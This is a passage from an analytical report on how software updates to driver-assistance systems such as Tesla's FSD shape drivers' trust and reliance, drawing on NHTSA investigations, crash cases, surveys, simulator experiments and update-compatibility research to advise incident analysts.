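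A fix for one intersection might change the car's map without changing its FSD version. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) allows for this by asking for the vehicle's software version, its FSD version and the version of the map at the location of each incident. For each alleged crash, NHTSA also requests a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes the driver's steering and braking, whether the car detected hands on the wheel, and how it classified the driver's attention. NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla's assessment is useful, but the company has an interest in the answer, so a coder should work from the timeline.

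These records would be very good for coding individual incidents but much less good for comparing versions, because NHTSA did not ask for miles by FSD version. It asked for monthly miles with FSD on and off, and for miles by whether the owner bought FSD, subscribed to it or had a free trial. It would therefore learn how many incidents happened on each version but not how far cars drove on it. Tesla must also list when it made each relevant change available, so an analyst could use the release dates to estimate each version's mileage, but only roughly.

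Complaints can rise after an update for reasons other than the update itself. NHTSA had 44 complaints when it opened the investigation and 62 by early December, an increase of 41% in eight weeks. Tesla began releasing FSD version 14 the month the investigation opened, so the new version could have caused some of the additional complaints. News of the investigation could also have prompted owners to report older incidents. The date and software version of each incident would help separate these explanations, because complaints prompted by the news would often concern earlier versions.

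Tesla also found it slow to identify relevant incidents in its own records. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla explained in January that keyword searches returned many unrelated items. It had 8,313 left to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and expected to analyse only 10 incidents a week after that. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. An outside researcher counting violations by keyword should expect the same trouble, and the count would also change if a new software version changed how owners describe a problem.

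### Crashes in glare and dust

NHTSA's other FSD investigation, EA26002, concerns an update, but NHTSA did not have the dates on which it was installed. FSD relies on cameras, and its software should detect when glare, dust or fog impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system alerted the driver to the cameras' poor performance either immediately before impact or not at all.

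Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

"Affected" could mean that the driver would have received an earlier warning and still crashed. Even if the update would have prevented all three crashes, the other six would still have happened. Nine crashes are also too few for a reliable estimate. If the update helped in 60% of such crashes, there would still be about a one in ten chance of finding three or fewer in a sample of nine.

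Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* summarises the evidence as failures before and after software updates. NHTSA more cautiously wrote that the data "raise concerns" about the original and updated systems. It had no list of updated cars, so it couldn't compare their failure rates. Outsiders can't check much of this because nearly all of the 55 documents Land Line found on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

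Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. If labelling improved while the update was being released, reported crashes could therefore rise even if actual crashes did not.

Coders should be cautious about attributing these crashes to over-trust. Low sun that blinds a camera can also blind a driver, so even a driver with well-calibrated trust might have seen the car ahead too late. If a human could have seen the road clearly, a driver who did nothing was probably over-relying on FSD. That driver might still have distrusted the cameras in glare but expected a warning when they stopped working, which is a separate function.

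An update that improves warnings could make drivers depend on them more, even as it makes the car safer. If the new version warns drivers in 8 of 10 cases of poor visibility instead of 2, they have better reason to wait for a warning, and those who come to depend on it will miss more of the two cases without one. An analyst could test this by comparing how early drivers took over in glare without a warning on the old and new versions.

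### Drivers' accounts of what was switched on

The analyst has to confirm that the system was controlling the car before coding any of this, because drivers may be mistaken about whether it was, and after a crash they have a reason to blame the automation.

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house near Houston at high speed and killed a woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that the driver told the sheriff's office he had been using the car's automated driving technology. The NTSB later found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An analyst who had coded the crash from the police report would have recorded a failure to monitor the automation, when the driver was in fact controlling the car's speed. He may have pressed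 the wrong pedal or believed the car would intervene, and the pedal's position doesn't show which.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed this and the police had not released the software version. If the logs confirm his account, a coder can record extreme over-reliance and a failure of the attention check. Until then, the coder should classify the crash as indeterminate and not count it under any software version.

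### China's rules on remote updates

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice requiring carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them. Updates that add automated driving functions need approval. In April 2025, the ministry told carmakers not to test unapproved driver-assistance software on their customers through remote updates.

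Digital Trends describes China's newer standard, GB 44721-2026, as the country's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which can drive without constant supervision in some conditions. It takes effect in July 2027 and does not cover Level 2 cars.

A dated official record of updates would give an analyst the release dates that NHTSA lacked for Tesla's visibility update. The analyst would still need to know when each car installed the software and how far it drove. The rules may also lead carmakers to combine several small updates into one large one, if filing takes time. Each version would then be in use for longer, with more crashes recorded, so a change in the crash rate would be easier to detect. But each release would contain more changes, making it harder to tell which ones drivers were responding to.

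## Checking the result against surveys, interviews and experiments

Drivers may rely on a car more after an update because they trust it more, or because something else has changed. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) had 16 people drive through a simulated city with construction zones. The drivers could switch the automation on and off as they liked. The simulation paused at some junctions while they rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100.

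Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that people use automation when their trust is above a personal threshold, their perceived risk is below a second threshold, or their workload is above a third. They then estimated each participant's thresholds. For most participants, reliance depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one participant.

Suppose a driver's threshold is 70 for trust and 30 for risk, and she rates her trust at 50. In a construction zone she rates the risk at 40 and drives by hand. After the zone she rates it at 20 and switches the automation on, although her trust is still 50. An update that makes the ride smoother could also lower her perceived risk and lead her to use the automation more without changing her trust. The study was small, its model fitted only some of the participants well, and the automation never failed, but it does show why a claim about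 trust needs a measure of trust.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". Jian and colleagues developed the scale from the words people associate with trust, not from watching people use machines.

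Spain, Bustamante and Bliss reported in 2008 that answers to the trust scale by Jian and colleagues (2000) formed two factors, trust and distrust, so a single total can hide a change in one of them. The scale also lists its distrustful statements first, and Gutzwiller and colleagues questioned in 2019 whether it biases answers in the system's favour.

One statement, "I am familiar with the system", is especially troublesome in a study of updates. If an update rearranges the display, a driver might lower that answer from 6 to 3. The average of the twelve answers then falls by 0.25, although the driver's belief about what the car can do has not changed. It is better to report that item separately.

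The scale also can't show whether trust is justified, because none of its statements refers to a measured capability. An analyst can add questions that do, such as how many of 100 stopped vehicles in its lane the car would brake for. If drivers say 60 before an update and 85 after it, while tests give 50 and 65, their over-trust (the calibration error *t* − *c*) has grown from 10 to 20. Incident records alone can't provide this error. People are not very good at estimating percentages, so the change between versions is probably more reliable than either figure.

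*Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) criticises earlier experiments for asking about trust only at the end, which misses short-term changes, and uses a continuous measure instead. A driver whose car brakes for no reason on Monday may distrust it until Wednesday and still give it a good rating at the end of the month. Drivers can't answer questions continuously on a real commute, but one question after each trip would catch more of these changes than a monthly survey.

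Drivers may not know what they are rating. *Do I have it?*, a survey of 1,487 American vehicle owners, compared what they believed about their cars' driver assistance with outside information about which features each model had. A survey about an update needs a similar check against the installation log, because someone who wrongly thinks the new version is running is rating the old one.

### The Iowa experiments

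Researchers at the University of Iowa have tested drivers' understanding of updates directly. Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), describes three studies of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The first tested whether trying an updated system improves drivers' understanding of it, and the second tested how knowledge of a familiar system carries over to a new one. The third used owner's manuals to analyze safety-critical tasks.

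*Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), a literature review for Minnesota's transportation department, summarises what appears to be the first study, by Kim, Mason, Gaspar and others. In the study, 96 drivers used adaptive cruise control in a large simulator and then received an update without training. The update gave some drivers pedestrian detection and others a traffic-jam function that took over more of the driving.

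Drivers who experienced pedestrian detection were more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it better. Drivers who experienced the traffic-jam function understood it better, but weren't necessarily more confident. For neither function did confidence correlate with understanding. (With 96 people, a correlation below about 0.2 would not reach statistical significance, so a weak link remains possible.)

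Feedback is one plausible reason for the difference. A traffic-jam function works continuously, so the driver can see what it does and doesn't do. Pedestrian detection may act only once, and a driver who has seen the car stop for one pedestrian can easily conclude that it stops for all of them.

People who are confident that they understand a car's automation may trust the car more. MnDOT also summarises an online survey of 2,528 Americans, which grouped people by how well they understood adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance and how confident they were in that understanding. Both confident groups, including the poorly informed one, reported more trust than the unconfident groups. If that holds after updates, an update like pedestrian detection could raise trust without improving anyone's knowledge of the system's limits.

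In Kim's second study, features that stayed the same helped drivers understand the new system, while inconsistencies between the old and new systems were associated with difficulty. An analyst who finds more incidents after an update should therefore check whether they cluster around changed functions rather than entirely new ones.

The Iowa group then tested educational material about the updates. The material helped with the complicated update, but with a simple one it could reduce drivers' confidence in their understanding. This may not be a problem if they had been overconfident. According to *Toyota Consumer Education*, the next part of the project, which Toyota's safety research centre sponsors, will bring drivers back for several simulator visits and vary when they receive the material. This should show how long an effect lasts, which is missing from the published results.

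Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023), in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, address the related problem of measuring the size of an update. They represent the system as a network of connected components, include the driver as one of the nodes, and compare the connections before and after the update. An analyst could use a score like this to choose which updates deserve a survey, but would have to calculate it before looking at the incidents. Otherwise, the choice will favour updates that happened to precede a month with many incidents.

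Operators' understanding of automation also changes without a software update. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* followed new owners for six months and found that they came to understand adaptive cruise control better, mostly because they learned its limitations. If an update had arrived in the third month, anyone comparing surveys from before and after it would have attributed some of that learning to the update.

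### What Tesla owners report

Interviews can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed online interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. Users gave software releases as one reason for changing how they used the system. Some used a new release briefly to test its limits, and some stopped using the system for a time because of bugs. Some also stopped temporarily because of sudden, unnecessary braking, which users connected with Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone. Others took over on unfamiliar roads because they had no experience of how the car performed there.

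Testing of this kind can distort operating records. Suppose 1,000 drivers each take over twice a day. After a new release, 100 of them seek out difficult junctions and take over 12 times a day. The fleet average rises from 2 to 3, and an analyst might read the 50% increase as a loss of trust. Drivers who stop using a buggy release also distort the records, because the remaining miles come from people less bothered by the bugs.

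In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 99 of the same interviews, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. They searched the transcripts for passages where words about driving tasks appeared near words about safety or trust, then read each passage to see whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had done so in 22 of the 24 passages expressing trust, but in only 1 of the 10 expressing a lack of trust.

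One user recalled that automatic lane changes cut people off when the feature first came out, but now rated them about as safe as the user's own lane changes. This user reported growing confidence in one function as the software improved, and an analyst could check that report against the function's actual record.

Another user felt very safe for a different reason, which was keeping a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. A rating of perceived safety would not show that this feeling came from the driver's own readiness. The keyword search has the same weakness, since it counted "comfort" towards both safety and trust. An interviewer can ask what makes the driver feel safe.

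The interviewees were not typical drivers. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited them through online communities, and most (91%) were men. Engineers made up 30%. People who discuss software releases on a forum are probably much more likely than other drivers to notice and test one. But they may not understand it better. In a survey of 634 American drivers that MnDOT describes, those who considered themselves technically sophisticated tended to know less about driver assistance and to be more confident about it. The interviews are good evidence that some owners test new releases, but not good evidence of how many do.

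Dikmen and Burns, in *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed Tesla drivers about Autopilot and Summon, which moves the car in and out of parking spaces. Drivers reported high trust in both. Those who had experienced unexpected behaviour trusted Autopilot less, but trust rose over time among drivers with and without such experiences. Trust also correlated with how often drivers used the systems and how well they thought they knew them.

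Because of that upward trend, higher trust after an update is weak evidence that the update raised it. Like the incident analysis, the survey needs a comparison group of drivers still on the old version, and drivers should answer before they know which group they will be in. A fall in trust would be stronger evidence of an effect, because it goes against the trend.

### Watching drivers' eyes and hands for weeks

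In-car cameras can record behavior that drivers forget or won't admit to. IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement from driving, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

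AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* reports a similar finding from 2023. The AAA Foundation studied 30 people with no experience of vehicle automation and found that they became more comfortable with Level 2 systems over time, and may have become too comfortable.

This kind of habituation is easily mistaken for the effect of an update. Suppose the share of time a driver shows signs of disengagement rises steadily from 10% to 20% over a month. If the car's software updates halfway through, the average is 12.5% on the old version and 17.5% on the new one, an apparent increase of 40% even though the update had no effect. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording the software version on every trip and giving the update to half the drivers at a randomly chosen time.

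In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention reminders, about 32 per 100 miles. Roughly half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the car to detect. A better steering sensor could therefore halve the reminders even if drivers' behavior didn't change.

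Drivers in that study also learned the pattern of the reminders. They responded sooner, so fewer warnings escalated, but they spent more time on other things around the reminders. From the warning log alone, they would have seemed more attentive, but the cameras showed that they had mostly become better at responding to the reminders in time.

MIT researchers led by Alberto Morando examined 290 times that Tesla owners switched Autopilot off. The drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards. Comparing the same driver a few seconds apart removes differences between people. But drivers also choose to take over when the road needs more attention, so Autopilot may not be responsible for the whole difference. To study an update, an analyst could compare this difference between the old and new versions.

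Drivers' gaze is a poor guide to what they understand about a system once they have used it for a while. In a simulator experiment with 78 drivers that MnDOT summarises, people who understood adaptive cruise control better looked at the road more at first, but the difference shrank as everyone gained experience with it. Drivers with similar glance patterns a month after an update may therefore have very different beliefs about what the new version can do.

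### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

Experiments can separate the effect of an update from the effects of other things happening at the same time. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people recruited online to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that made its mistakes on a recognisable kind of object. The participants learned when to ignore the advice. The researchers then replaced the system with a more accurate one. When the new system made mistakes on objects where the old advice had been right, people followed the bad advice, and the team's results got worse although the AI had improved.

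Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version handles 80 of 100 situations and the new one 90, with an overlap of 72.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 |
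| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 |

The score is 72/80 = 0.90. The new version fails half as often as the old one, but 8 of its 10 failures happened in situations that drivers have learned to leave to the car.

In a hypothetical case, drivers catch 95% of failures where they expect trouble and 50% where they don't. On the old version, they expect trouble in the 20 situations it can't handle, and miss one failure on average. The updated version fails in 8 situations where they don't expect trouble and 2 where they do, so they miss 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 4.1. Missed failures have roughly quadrupled, although the drivers watch the car in each situation just as they did before. If the new version had handled all 80 situations the old one could, plus 10 more, they would miss only 0.5.

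A score of 0.90 is no higher than these two versions would get if their mistakes were unrelated, since 90% of 80 is 72. Versions this accurate cannot score below 0.875, so analysts should compare the score with the new version's accuracy rather than with zero. The score also treats every situation alike, even though eight new failures at parking speed are not equivalent to eight on a motorway.

Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining could produce quite incompatible updates, and that penalising new errors during training could improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Megha Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2020 that compatibility problems appear even when developers retrain a system on the same kind of data, because training involves randomness. Training on large, noisy datasets often made compatibility much worse while accuracy rose. In 2021, Sijie Yan and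 colleagues proposed a training method to reduce "negative flips", their term for cases that an old image classifier got right and its replacement gets wrong.

The later two papers study only the software and do not test whether people rely on it wrongly after an update. Kim's finding that inconsistent features make a new system harder to understand is consistent with Bansal's experiment. But participants in that experiment sorted objects and got immediate feedback on every decision, while a driver might take months to encounter a new failure even once.

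The score suggests a test for incident analysts, in which the manufacturer replays the same recorded drives through both software versions and lists the situations that only the old version handled. If drivers miss interventions mostly in those situations after the update, outdated knowledge is a better explanation than a general rise in trust. If they miss interventions equally often in situations that neither version could handle, they are probably watching less overall.

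### When the direct measure and the records disagree

A survey may find no change in trust after an update, even though drivers miss more of the occasions when they need to intervene, because trust rose in only a small group. For example, if trust rises from 5 to 7 on a seven-point scale among 5% of drivers and stays the same among the rest, the average rises by only 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1.2, an analyst comparing separate samples from before and after the update would need about 2,300 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The 5% could still account for many of the crashes. Surveying the same people twice requires fewer of them and shows whose answers changed.

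The survey and the records may also cover different situations. If the survey measures trust in lane-keeping on motorways, for example, it is weak evidence about crashes at traffic lights. The analyst should check that both sources cover the same software versions, kinds of road and weeks since installation, then repeat the comparison using only the data where they overlap.

If the disagreement remains, camera data can help resolve it, provided the same rule for a long glance applies to both versions. If drivers look away more but report the same trust, the change in reliance is real, and perceived risk, habit or a more lenient attention check may explain it. Stated trust and choices also diverged in the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues. If drivers look away no more than before, the extra misses may come from harder failures or confusion about modes, and interviews with the drivers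 involved can help distinguish the two. The interviewer should also speak to drivers who coped with the same situation, because they may hold the same beliefs.

In the opposite case, where trust rises but the incident record stays flat, the first thing to check is the confidence interval. With only a few dozen crashes, a flat record can't rule out a large increase in missed interventions. If the interval is narrow, the next step is to compare drivers' estimates of the new version's performance with test results, since trust may have risen by no more than the car improved.

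If the two results still can't be reconciled, the analyst should report what each one supports rather than average them or choose the more striking one. For example, an analyst with good glance data and an inconclusive survey can report that drivers left the car unwatched more often on the new version, without drawing a conclusion about trust.
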